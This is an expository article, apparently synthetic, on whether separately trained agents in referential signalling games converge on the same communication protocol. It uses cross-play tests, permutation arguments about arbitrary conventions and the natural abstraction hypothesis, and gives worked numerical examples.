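# Do independently trained agents arrive at the same communication protocol?

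## What an emergent protocol is and what it would mean for two to converge

An emergent protocol is a mapping between messages and meanings that artificial agents develop in training without being given a language. The agents are usually neural networks. They start with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and a set of meaningless symbols, and they earn a reward only by completing a task for which one of them lacks some information. When training succeeds, the agents use the symbols to pass that information from one to the other.

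The idea of an emergent protocol goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 described a signalling game in which a speaker and a listener must agree between themselves on what their signals mean. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau et al., 2024), a survey of 181 publications, traces the computer-science field to that game. It dates the field's recent growth to 2016–2018, when researchers began to study emergent language with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from a reward.

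The symbols have no meaning before training, so two pairs of agents trained separately may use them differently. One pair might use symbol 7 for dark objects while another uses it for round ones. Researchers disagree about how similar the protocols of separately trained agents become. Some hold that each pair invents an arbitrary code. Others expect the same categories under different labels. This fits the broader natural abstraction conjecture, which holds that many different learners find the same summaries of the world because its structure favours them. Still others look for training methods that let separately trained agents communicate the first time they interact. Comparing these views requires a definition of "the same protocol", which depends on how the agents learn.

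### The referential game

Most experiments use a referential game, a cooperative game in which a sender observes a target and sends a message, and a receiver must pick out or reconstruct the target. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, built a version with 463 concepts such as cat, sofa and car, each a list of yes-or-no attributes (has a tail, is black, has wheels). A round goes like this:

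1. The program draws one concept as the target and four others as distractors.
2. The sender gets the target alone and composes a message from an alphabet of 100 symbols, up to a maximum length.
3. The receiver gets the message and all five candidates, with no mark on the target, and chooses one.
4. Both agents earn 1 if the receiver chose the target and 0 if it did not.

In the reconstruction variant, the receiver gets no candidates and must infer every attribute of the target from the message. The two variants are inherently similar, according to *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022).

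Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, defines a protocol as the sender's mapping from objects to messages together with the receiver's mapping from a message and a set of candidates to a choice. Training fits these mappings to each other within one pair of agents. A test of convergence combines the sender's mapping from one pair with the receiver's mapping from another.

### How a reward becomes a protocol

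The sender turns a target into a probability for each possible message and draws a message at random from those probabilities. After the round, a learning rule adjusts its weights. The usual choice is the policy-gradient rule, which Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, write in this form:

gradient of the loss = −E[ ∇ log π(m | x) · R ]

Here x is the target, m the message, π(m | x) the probability the sender gave that message, R the reward, and E an average over rounds. Training moves the weights against this gradient, so a rewarded message becomes more probable for the same target. Implementers usually subtract the average reward from R, which makes a failed message less probable, and add a small bonus for varied output so that the sender keeps trying alternatives.

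The receiver can learn by the same rule, or by ordinary supervised learning, since the right answer for each message is known. Some researchers join the two agents into a single network during training, replacing the discrete message with a differentiable approximation so that the receiver's error can be used to update the sender directly. This makes training more stable, but Rita and colleagues consider it less realistic because separate minds have no such link. In the version by Lazaridou and colleagues, the agents share no weights and learn only from whether the round succeeded.

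Suppose an untrained sender happens to emit symbol 12 for "cat". The receiver guesses, and one guess in five is right. After a correct guess, both networks shift slightly towards pairing 12 with cats, which makes the same success more likely in later rounds, and the pairing gets stronger. If the sender had emitted symbol 40 instead, the networks would have learned to pair 40 with cats and received just as much reward.

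The same point holds for whole protocols. Swapping the symbols in the sender's output and making the same swap in the receiver's input leaves a successful pair's score unchanged. With n one-symbol messages there are n! such rearrangements, which is 2 for two messages, 24 for four, and 3,628,800 for ten. *Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the training loss into an information part, which shrinks as messages distinguish the targets better, and a co-adaptation part, which shrinks as the receiver's interpretation of the messages comes to match the sender's. Neither part depends on which symbol is used for which target, which leads to the same conclusion.

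A convention is a solution that works because partners share it, when another would have worked as well. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two players who earn a point if they pull the same one of ten identical levers. Players who train together settle on a lever and always score, while two strangers match one time in ten. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or by swerving right. Robots trained separately crash half the time. In referential games, the possible conventions are nearly interchangeable because there is generally no penalty for sending any message, as *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) points out. If some messages carried larger penalties than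 others, some of the conventions would no longer be interchangeable.

### What differs from one run to another

A run is one complete training of a pair or population of agents from a random starting point. The seed is the number that initializes the random-number generator, which in turn determines the initial weights, the messages the sender happens to try and the order of the targets. Separate runs are most alike when they differ only in seed.

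The data, the design of the networks and many small choices in the code can also vary. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, for example, every new run draws its own split of the objects into training and test sets. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, note that a proper test would have several independent teams build the same method from its description, but that researchers almost always retrain a single implementation with new seeds because the proper test costs too much.

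They checked whether using new seeds in place of new code gives misleading results. In Yokai, a benchmark for coordination with unfamiliar partners, they trained 176 agent policies across 22 implementations of one method, which differed in network type, learning-rate schedule and similar details. They dropped eleven implementations that played too badly. Among the rest, separately trained agents scored 4.89 together on average when they came from the same implementation and 4.85 when they came from different ones, a difference well within the noise. So new seeds were a fair substitute for new code in this case. But the result comes from a single environment and a method that Hu and colleagues designed for play with unfamiliar partners, so it may not carry over to ordinary referential games.

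Finally, a run may train a population, a group of agents that train with one another in changing pairs, so two runs produce two communities. Kim, whose agents communicate by drawing sketches, trained 16 such groups with no contact between groups and tested senders from each group on receivers from the other 15.

### Three things that could converge

Two runs could converge on the whole mapping, so that their senders use the same message for the same target. Either run's receiver could then replace the other's.

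Two protocols could also converge only on the partition, which is how a protocol divides the possible meanings into categories, whatever labels the categories carry. Protocols often have fewer messages than there are things to talk about. When Lazaridou and colleagues limited messages to two symbols, their agents used 31 distinct messages for 363 concepts and still succeeded in 92% of rounds. Another run might form the same 31 groups but attach different messages to them.

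The weakest possibility is that only the internal representations converge, meaning the vectors each network computes from its input. Researchers compare these vectors using representational similarity analysis. They measure how similar the vectors are for every pair of items in a set, separately for each network, and then correlate the two lists of similarities. The method works even if the networks use vectors of different lengths.

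Partners can agree closely on this measure while their representations drift away from the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, trained sender–receiver pairs on photographs with 100 seeds. In the successful runs, the sender's and receiver's representations correlated at 0.98 with each other but at only 0.33 with the network features they had received as input. The agents could even play the game with pairs of random-noise images, winning 95% of rounds, where guessing would win 50%. The 0.98 correlation is between partners in one run, so it gives no reason to think that a second run would drift in the same direction. Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same drift with a newer vision network. They point out that two agents can score high either because both stay close to the input or because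 both move away from it together. Only closeness to the input would give agents from different runs something in common.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares separate training runs of networks that send no messages. It trained image autoencoders (networks that compress a picture into a vector and rebuild it) from five seeds. The encoder from one run did not work with the decoder from another. Networks that described each picture by its similarity to a set of reference pictures did work together, with errors 5 to 35 times smaller. The runs had apparently produced much the same pattern of similarities in different coordinates. This agreement does not determine which pictures a sender would group under the same message.

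These possibilities predict different results when a sender meets a receiver from another run:

| What separate runs share | Before relabelling | After the best relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mapping | As good as with the trained partner | The same; there is nothing to repair |
| The partition only | Near chance on average | As good as with the trained partner |
| Internal representations only | Near chance on average | Partial success, depending on how far the categories overlap |
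| None of these | Near chance on average | No better than for unrelated codes |

The entry for a shared partition is "near chance" because a random reshuffling of n labels leaves, on average, exactly one label in its place. Two runs with the same n equally common categories and independently chosen labels will therefore agree on about one message in n, the same odds as with the levers.

### The cross-play matrix and relabelling

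To run the test, researchers train S runs and pair every sender with every receiver. The results fill an S × S table, the cross-play matrix, with senders in the rows and receivers in the columns. If J(i, j) is the success rate of sender i with receiver j, then:

- self-play = the mean of the diagonal entries J(i, i), where agents meet the partners they trained with
- cross-play = the mean of the S(S − 1) entries off the diagonal, where a sender from one run meets a receiver from another

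Zero-shot communication is success off the diagonal when agents first meet, with no further training. Wolski and colleagues measure reliance on private conventions by the gap between the diagonal and off-diagonal means. The matrix need not be symmetric. Kim scores communication from group g to group h separately from communication from h to g.

Two studies illustrate the extremes. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) trained 25 pairs on a simulated task in which a flying observer signals to a ground vehicle which of four sectors holds its goal. Their plot of the matrix is bright along the diagonal and dark elsewhere, meaning that agents did much better with their own partners than with others. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five seeds did about as well with strangers as with their own partners. However, that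 task has no messages, and less depends on convention when agents share a road.

The off-diagonal scores mean little without a chance level, the score a receiver gets by ignoring the message. With K equally plausible candidates, chance is 1/K, which is 20% for the five candidates of Lazaridou and colleagues and 10% for the ten that Kim uses. Other clues can raise it. When Lazaridou and colleagues drew distractors from realistic contexts, so that a goat appeared beside a sheep and a cow, agents reached up to 40% early in training by picking at random among the items that fitted the topic. Chauhan and Bera found that a vehicle trained without messages never reached its goal, while a simple scripted controller, also without messages, succeeded 24% of the time. The baseline should therefore be the best strategy that uses no messages, because comparing against a network that failed to learn one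 can make a channel look more useful than it is.

Relabelling means translating one run's messages into another's by a fixed permutation of symbols, a dictionary that stays the same for every target. The experimenter looks for the permutation that gives the highest score:

relabelled cross-play (i, j) = the maximum over permutations σ of the success rate of receiver j when sender i's message m arrives as σ(m)

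A computer can match the symbols of two protocols without changing either network. If there are only a few symbols, it can try every permutation. If there are more, it can count how often sender i uses message a when sender j uses message b for the same input, then find the pairing of a's with b's that covers the most cases.

Because the search keeps the best of many candidates, it will improve the score somewhat even for codes that have nothing in common. Chauhan and Bera also tried a shuffled alignment, which should destroy any real correspondence, and it still closed about 9% of the gap between self-play and cross-play. A gain from relabelling is evidence of real correspondence only to the extent that it exceeds the gain from a shuffled control.

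Relabelling may also fail to turn one run's protocol into the other's when both runs have found perfect solutions. Chauhan and Bera computed exactly every optimal protocol for a small game. With two or four symbols, all the optimal protocols were relabellings of one another, but with three symbols they split into two families that no relabelling connects.

### A worked example: six shades, two messages

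Take six shades of grey, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), and two messages, X and Y. Three runs produce the following protocols:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | X | X | Y | Y | Y |
| B | Y | Y | Y | X | X | X |
| C | X | X | X | X | Y | Y |

Count a round as correct when the target is one of the shades that the receiver's own run assigns to the message. A receiver that ignored the message and chose a category by tossing a coin would be right half the time, so chance is 50%. The cross-play matrix is:

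| Sender ↓ / Receiver → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| C | 83% | 17% | 100% |

Self-play is 100% and average cross-play is 33%. Runs A and B divide the shades identically but swap the labels, so they fail on every shade. Exchanging X and Y in one run raises their cross-play score from 0% to 100%. Only a systematic mismatch can produce a score as far below chance as 0%. If many runs shared this partition and each picked its labels by a coin toss, half of the off-diagonal entries would be 100% and half 0%. Their mean would be 50%, the same as if the receivers ignored the messages. It helps to train enough runs and to look at the separate entries as well as the average, because Wolski and colleagues found in their experiments that cross-play scores tended to fall into several clusters.

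Run C's boundary is one shade away from A's, so the two agree on every shade except 4 and score 5 out of 6, or 83%. Swapping the labels would lower that to 1 in 6, so 83% is the best any dictionary can do. Between B and C, the swap raises the score from 17% to 83%. After relabelling, average cross-play for the three runs is 89%, and the missing 11 points are due entirely to the position of C's boundary.

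The 89% should also be compared with chance. If two runs each split the six shades into two groups of three at random, ignoring lightness, they would still agree on 70% of shades on average after the best relabelling, because with two labels one of the two dictionaries always gets at least half the shades right. An 83% match between A and C is therefore modest evidence of a shared partition, and strong evidence would require more shades, more messages or more runs. A and C could still have identical internal representations, with all six shades in the same order and at the same distances, and differ only in where the sender divides the shades into groups.

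### Other uses of "self-play" and "cross-play"

Some papers use these words differently. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses "self-play" for an agent paired with a copy of itself and "cross-play" for an agent paired with another member of its training group. Its agents both send and receive messages while they search a grid for the more valuable of two items. Two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7% of games together but in 6.5% when each played with its own copy, because each had learned to send one code and read another. When three agents trained together, success with a copy rose to 94.4%. None of these scores comes from pairing agents from separate runs.

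*Learning Translations* (2024) uses "self-play" to mean training in which the agents share weights and a central process optimises them together. From here on, self-play means testing agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play means testing a sender from one run with a receiver from another.

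## The view that every pair invents its own arbitrary code

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, traces the idea that signals are conventional and arise by chance to the Greek philosopher Democritus. Its modern version comes from David Lewis. For emergent protocols, the idea implies that each run settles on one of many equally good codes, and that two runs agree only by luck.

### Lewis's account of convention

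Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* defends the common view that words "might be used to mean almost anything" and mean what they do because their users have come to an understanding. The philosopher W. V. Quine had objected that conventions are agreements, that nobody ever agreed on what words mean, and that the first speakers would have needed a language to make such an agreement. Lewis replied that a convention can arise without any agreement.

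Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which the parties' interests mostly coincide. There must be at least two combinations of actions in which each party would do worse by changing its own action alone, and nobody would gain if any other single party changed theirs. One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes. To restore the connection, one party had to call back while the other waited, and it became the habit for the original caller to do so. A rule that the called party should call back, or the older of the two, would have worked almost as well. In Lewis's first definition, a convention is a regularity that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow as long as the others do.

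Neural networks in a referential game need not have expectations about one another. But according to *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on Lewis's account, later work has kept the simpler core idea that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems. An emergent protocol fits that description, since it would work equally well with its messages shuffled among the meanings. Skyrms notes that there seems to be no sufficient reason for one code to arise rather than another.

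### Why strangers should do no better than chance

There are n! equally good codes for n meanings and n free messages, and we can predict from this alone how well agents from separate runs will understand each other.

Suppose the n meanings are equally common and every run ends with a perfect code. Let s(x) be the message that one run's sender uses for meaning x, and let r(m) be the meaning that another run's receiver takes from message m. Both codes are one-to-one, so the mapping from x to r(s(x)) is a permutation of the meanings. A round succeeds when r(s(x)) = x, which means that x is a fixed point of this permutation.

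If all n! codes are equally likely and the runs are independent, all n! permutations are equally likely. A particular meaning stays in place in (n − 1)! of them, because the other n − 1 meanings can go in any order. So the probability that the agents understand each other on that meaning is (n − 1)!/n! = 1/n. The expected number of fixed points across all n meanings is therefore n × 1/n = 1, and the expected cross-play score is 1/n, which is chance.

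With three meanings, all the cases fit in a table. Suppose the sender's run uses message a for meaning 1, b for 2 and c for 3:

| Receiver's run: messages for meanings 1, 2, 3 | Meanings understood | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 2 and 3 | 100% |
| a, c, b | 1 | 33% |
| c, b, a | 2 | 33% |
| b, a, c | 3 | 33% |
| b, c, a | none | 0% |
| c, a, b | none | 0% |

Of the six codes, one agrees on all three meanings, three agree on one, and two agree on none, so on average a code agrees on one meaning in three. With ten meanings, about 37% of pairs of runs would agree on none and another 37% on exactly one.

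The prediction holds whether the runs find good or bad protocols. Suppose that messages are single symbols and that the initial weights, the learning rule and the reward treat all symbols alike. Then any protocol is as likely to emerge as the same protocol with its symbols shuffled. A receiver from another run is therefore equally likely to get any symbol for a given target, so its choice is unrelated to the target and it will score at chance when averaged over many runs. The cross-play matrix of Chauhan and Bera broadly follows this pattern.

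### What simple learners provably do

Counting the perfect codes does not show that learners will reach one. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that a very simple kind of reinforcement learning reaches a perfect code in the smallest signalling game. The game has two equally likely states of the world, 1 and 2, two signals, A and B, and two acts. The players win if the act matches the state.

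Each player chooses by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls marked A and B, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls marked 1 and 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round the sender draws from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on the ball, and the receiver draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on the ball. Both put their balls back, and after a win each adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn. After a loss the urns stay as they were. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses urns in the same way to explain how its agents learn.

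Suppose the first win comes in state 1, with signal A. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two A's and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two 1's and one 2. The next time state 1 comes up, the players will win using A with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, up from 1/4 at the start. The odds in state 2 change too, although the players haven't won there yet. They now win there using A with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while the probability of winning using B is still 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The first win has therefore made state 2 more likely to end up with signal B.

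Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the share of rounds won tends to 1. Because the urns start out the same, the players are equally likely to end up using A for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse. The hard part was to rule out "babbling", in which the signal has nothing to do with the state and the players win only half their rounds. Babbling is also an equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing alone. The proof tracks a quantity that is zero when the sender's signals carry no information, positive when they lean towards one code and negative when they lean towards the other. On average, learning pushes this quantity further from zero, so an early accidental lean tends to grow.

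The even odds depend on the urns' starting contents. If these are unequal, learners still reach a perfect code, but the probability of each code may differ from 1/2. If every run had probability p of reaching a given code, two runs would match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% for p = 0.5 and 82% for p = 0.9. Separate seeds give networks different starting weights, so runs may be biased toward different codes. A bias shared by all the runs would raise cross-play success above chance.

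The guarantee of a perfect code does not extend to larger games. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analysed the same learning rule with any number of states and signals. They proved that the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but that the players have a positive probability of getting stuck with an imperfect code. Their theorem does not give the size of that probability. In one such code, with three states and three signals, states 1 and 2 share signal A while state 3 uses both B and C. The receiver has to guess whenever it gets A, so the players win two rounds in three on average. Another run might merge states 2 and 3 instead, and no relabelling of signals would turn one code into the other.

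### Separate codes within one pair

In many games, each agent both sends and receives messages, so a pair needs a code for each direction. The reward requires both codes to work but not to match. If they arise independently, an agent understands its own messages no better than those of an agent it never trained with, because training never required it to use the same code for speaking and listening.

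*Convention for One* makes a related point about people. In one of its examples, Kate often wakes at night and cannot remember whether she has taken her pill, so she starts tipping over the bottle to tell her later self that she has. The earlier Kate is the sender and the later Kate is the receiver, and the opposite signal would have worked just as well. Some philosophers have denied that people can have conventions with themselves, on the grounds that they already know what they did, but Kate does not always remember. A network with separate parts for speaking and listening has a similar problem unless something in its training links the two.

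Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, tested whether such a link appears by itself. Two agents each saw half of an image, exchanged messages and then chose which of ten captions described the whole. A round counted as a success only if both chose correctly. Over five runs, partners trained together had a high success rate, but when each agent played with a copy of itself, success fell to 10%, the chance level. Like the pairs of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues, these agents had learned to speak one code and understand another. Agents trained in groups of three, four, five, eight or ten did as well with themselves as with others.

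Adding a third agent to a pair can make all of them speak the same code. Assume that every agent has one speaking code and one listening code, and that each message has one meaning. In a pair, Ann's listening code has to fit only Bob's speaking code, and Bob's listening code has to fit only Ann's, so the two can speak differently. If Cy joins and talks to both, Ann's listening code has to fit both Bob's and Cy's speaking codes, so Bob and Cy must speak alike. Bob's listening code has to fit both Ann's and Cy's speaking codes, so Ann and Cy must speak alike. All three now speak the same code, and each agent can understand its own messages.

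The code a community shares is still arbitrary. Graesser and colleagues trained two communities in isolation, then let some members of each play with members of the other. When one community was larger, the final protocol was close to that community's original one, because more agents already used it. Agents using the smaller community's original protocol scored near chance with agents using the final one, so the two communities must have had quite different codes before they met, even though each was consistent internally.

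Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, tried to link speaking and listening during training. In their referential game, one agent always spoke and the other always listened. After each round, each agent also practised alone, with its own speaker talking to its own listener. One version of the game used items with a colour, a style and a shape, each with ten possible values, and a vocabulary of 30 words. When the agents swapped roles, pairs built on LSTM networks succeeded in 96.3% of rounds, against 21.1% without solitary practice. In a second version, with real-world concepts such as pelican and fork, LSTM pairs succeeded in only 34.5% of rounds, while pairs built on transformer networks succeeded in 86.2%.

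But a word referred to one mix of attributes when the first agent spoke and a different mix when the second did. The agents could still succeed often with two vocabularies because a listener can learn several messages for the same thing. An agent used a single vocabulary for both speaking and listening only when Lovering and Pavlick replaced the other learner with a scripted partner, whose fixed vocabulary it adopted.

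### Successful misunderstandings

Two agents can also succeed while interpreting a signal differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a signalling game played from separate rooms. The sender sees a red or green light but not what the receiver does. The receiver gets the signal and opens or closes a switch without seeing the light. Both get the same reward. Neither knows in advance which switch position goes with which light, so an agent cannot infer from success what its partner did.

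Kondylidis and colleagues measured success and understanding separately. They tested understanding by checking whether the sender's intent was met, meaning that the sender would have taken the same action as the receiver if given the same signal. They call a round with a positive reward but an unmet intent a successful misunderstanding. For example, suppose the correct response to a red light is to open a switch. Ann sends X for red, and Bob opens the switch when he gets X. When Bob is the sender, he uses Y for red, and Ann opens the switch when she gets Y. They always succeed, but Ann would close the switch if she received X.

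They ran each experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds of training followed by another 10,000 after a change of partners:

| Group in training | Reward after training | Intent met after training | Change | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all interacting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of them kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | All may interact | 0.71 |

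The 49% for pairs is an average over very different runs. The sender's intent was met almost always in 40% of the runs and almost never in another 40%. This is close to the permutation argument's prediction that two codes chosen independently from the two available would match half the time. Success rates alone would not have distinguished these runs.

When a third agent joined, pairs whose codes matched learned to include it, while pairs whose codes were opposed generally did not return to full success. In the opposed pairs, the newcomer hears X from Ann when the light is red and X from Bob when it is green, so no single reading of X works for both. Part of the failure may be due to the training schedule, though. The agents' random exploration fell to zero halfway through the first phase, so they were unlikely to try anything new after the newcomer arrived. Agents that kept exploring might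 have repaired the mismatch.

From these results, Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared interpretation requires at least three agents and that every agent must be able to interact with every other. Four agents were not enough when they trained in two groups and each agent talked only to members of the other group. About half of those runs ended in successful misunderstandings, and final reward after the groups mixed was 0.68. Members of the same group had never interacted, yet their signals were more alike than those of the population as a whole, with an alignment score of 0.86 against 0.64. The reasoning about Ann, Bob and Cy explains why, since two agents who speak to the same listeners have to speak alike. It also suggests that the second condition is stricter than necessary, because the population only needs a closed loop with an odd number of agents, the smallest being a triangle.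 Kondylidis and colleagues say that in a larger population three mutually successful agents are enough to check everyone else.

The same two conditions held when the experiments were repeated with unequal rewards and with three states and three actions. But the conditions only make the members of a group agree with each other. Two groups of three, trained separately on the two-state game, could each reach a perfect shared code, with only an even chance that the two codes match.

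### Where the argument is weakest

The permutation argument assumes that sending a message doesn't lower an agent's payoff and that only habit ties messages to meanings. Lewis warned that not every feature of a language is conventional. For instance, no human language relies on ultrasonic whistles because people could not use them, not because of a convention. Skyrms allows that some signals in nature may have begun with "natural salience", a prior fit between a signal and its meaning, but he sets this aside to study the case where it is hardest for signalling to emerge.

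The prediction changes even if messages differ only slightly in how much effort they take to send. Suppose five of ten messages are easy to send and five are hard, and agents always use the easy ones for the five most common meanings. The number of possible codes falls from 3,628,800 to 5! × 5! = 14,400. Two runs now agree on each meaning with probability 1/5, which doubles expected cross-play from 10% to 20%. If all ten messages took different amounts of effort and all ten meanings had different frequencies, exactly one code would minimize average effort, and agents that reliably found it would understand each other immediately.

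Even when one code has a higher payoff than the others, learners may not find it. Lewis notes that the police punish Americans who drive on the left, but that this hardly affects which side they choose, because a sensible driver would drive on the left if everyone else did. Unequal payoffs can therefore leave several stable solutions, some more likely than others. O'Connor's *Measuring Conventionality* (2020) treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree and proposes a measure of how far a solution could have been otherwise. For emergent protocols, the practical question is how much a given game and network favour some codes over others.

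The argument also applies better to individual symbols than to longer messages. Renaming symbols can turn "aab" into "bba" but never into "abc". Separate runs could therefore agree on when to repeat a symbol, or on which meanings get longer messages, without agreeing on what any symbol means.

The largest gap in this view is that it takes the categories for granted. The counting starts from a fixed list of meanings, one for each message, and covers only the ways to shuffle the labels. When there are fewer messages than things to talk about, the reward can favour one way of grouping those things, regardless of which message labels which group. Skyrms gives an example with three states, two signals and two acts. One act is right for state 1 and the other for state 3, while in state 2 both earn something, in proportions that the designer can vary. If the first act has the higher payoff in state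 2, the best code groups states 1 and 2. If the second does, the best code groups states 2 and 3. The two signals are interchangeable in either case, so the payoffs can favour the same grouping in every run while the labels stay arbitrary.

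## The view that separate runs find the same categories under different labels

In Skyrms's game with three states and two signals, the payoffs can make one grouping of the states best while the signals stay interchangeable. Some researchers expect the same of learners in general. They accept that labels are conventions but doubt that categories are. They reason that agents in separate runs face the same world with the same shortage of messages, so they should divide it into the same categories. Two agents from different runs would then fail to communicate at first, but would understand each other perfectly once someone translated their labels.

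### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known form of this expectation comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
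- Convergence: many kinds of cognitive system learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only its angle of rotation. Balls bouncing in a closed box show why the other details stop being useful. Tiny uncertainties about the balls' positions and speeds grow until the starting arrangement no longer helps with prediction. Only the quantities that never change still help: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Any observer predicting the box's later state can use only these, whatever kind of mind it has.

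A sender with few messages has to leave something out. If Wentworth is right, senders in separate runs will leave out the same details and keep the same summaries, though each run will use its own symbols for them.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that this must happen under certain conditions. They imagine two agents that learn probabilistic models of the same environment and end up making the same predictions about two parts of it, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the two parts by a latent, a hidden quantity that the agent infers, and the two agents may use quite different latents. A latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

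- Mediation: once the latent's value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent's value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Someone can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, studying the molecules in one chunk gives them no further information about those in a distant chunk.

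If both agents use natural latents, then by mediation the first agent's latent captures everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. By redundancy, the second agent's latent can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it depends only on what they have in common. The first latent therefore determines the second, and the same argument with the agents swapped shows that the second determines the first. Their values match one to one, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do. If the latents take only a few values, they differ only in how those values are labelled.

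Wentworth and Lorell also proved a converse. An agent can be sure that its latent is a function of any other agent's latent only if its own latent is natural, because the other agent might use X₁ alone or X₂ alone as its latent. The results still hold when the conditions are slightly violated, but some uncertainty then remains about one agent's latent given the other's.

An earlier essay, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), tried this on real data. It ran a standard clustering algorithm twice, from different starting points, on four measurements each of about 150 iris flowers. The cluster label carried 1.57 bits of information in each run. Knowing a flower's label in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other, so the two runs shared about 86% of the information. The view predicts this pattern for separate seeds, but the evidence comes from two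 runs of one algorithm on the same four measurements.

Not every game has an informative natural latent. When a game's designer draws each object's colour, shape and size independently, the only latent that meets both conditions is a constant. If senders then have too few messages to name every object, the theorem gives no reason to expect them to group objects by colour rather than by shape. The measurements of irises, however, vary together. The hypothesis therefore makes a clearer prediction for agents that talk about natural objects than for agents that talk about invented objects with independent attributes.

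Pressure to compress may also be too weak by itself to make protocols converge, because the shortest possible code for some data can be an unreadable jumble. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains a theory by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat that instead scores a way of organising information by how much of it one must retrieve to answer a set of questions. Information that several answers share is then best stored separately. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly efficient ways of organising the same data use approximately equivalent variables. By this reasoning, protocols should converge more when messages have to serve many purposes than when they serve one narrow game.

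### An objection about goals, and Wentworth's reply

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the forum where Wentworth publishes much of his work, argues that learners share concepts almost entirely because the learners are alike. In its main example, a player moves a cursor over a 6 × 6 grid of black or white pixels and can flip the pixel beneath it. One system scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. If its program must be short, it will probably develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half". Another system earns points for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the middle square, so it needs the categories "rim" and "middle". The two systems see the same grid and have the same memory limits, yet they divide the grid differently. A third system with unlimited memory could list the right action for each of the 36 pixels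 and form no categories.

Wentworth replied in the comments that failure to converge across different goals would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis, but only for agents whose goals demand general abilities and who acquire them. A capable agent could in principle reason without natural abstractions, but it would need vastly more computation or data. In his view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker agents use some of them, and agents with similar senses and goals use more similar subsets.

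That reply protects the hypothesis for very capable agents, but agents in referential games are usually narrow. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* made the related point that the best lossy compression of data depends on one's goals, while the best lossless compression does not. The lossy case applies to senders with too few messages to distinguish every input.

Wentworth and his critic should make the same prediction about runs that differ only in their seed, because the agents share a world, senses, a network design and a reward. The two would disagree about runs in which the agents see differently or have different jobs.

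### Why scarce messages favour some categories

The argument for shared categories needs only two assumptions, that the game rewards accuracy and that the sender has fewer messages than meanings. It doesn't depend on any claim about nature.

Take three equally likely items at positions 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and a sender with two messages. The receiver gets the message and names a position, and the pair loses the square of the distance between that position and the item. The receiver's best answer to a message is the average position of the items that share it. There are three ways to divide the items between two messages:

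| Partition | Receiver's best answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {5} | 0.5 and 5 | (0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.17 |
| {0} and {1, 5} | 0 and 3 | (0 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 2.67 |
| {0, 5} and {1} | 2.5 and 1 | (6.25 + 0 + 6.25) / 3 = 4.17 |

Every pair that finds the best protocol groups 0 with 1, so these pairs can differ only in which message they use for each group. If two pairs use opposite labels, a receiver from one will answer 5 when the other's sender means 0 or 1, and 0.5 when it means 5. The average loss is then 20.42, worse than the 4.67 from ignoring messages and always answering 2. Swapping the two labels brings the loss back to 0.17.

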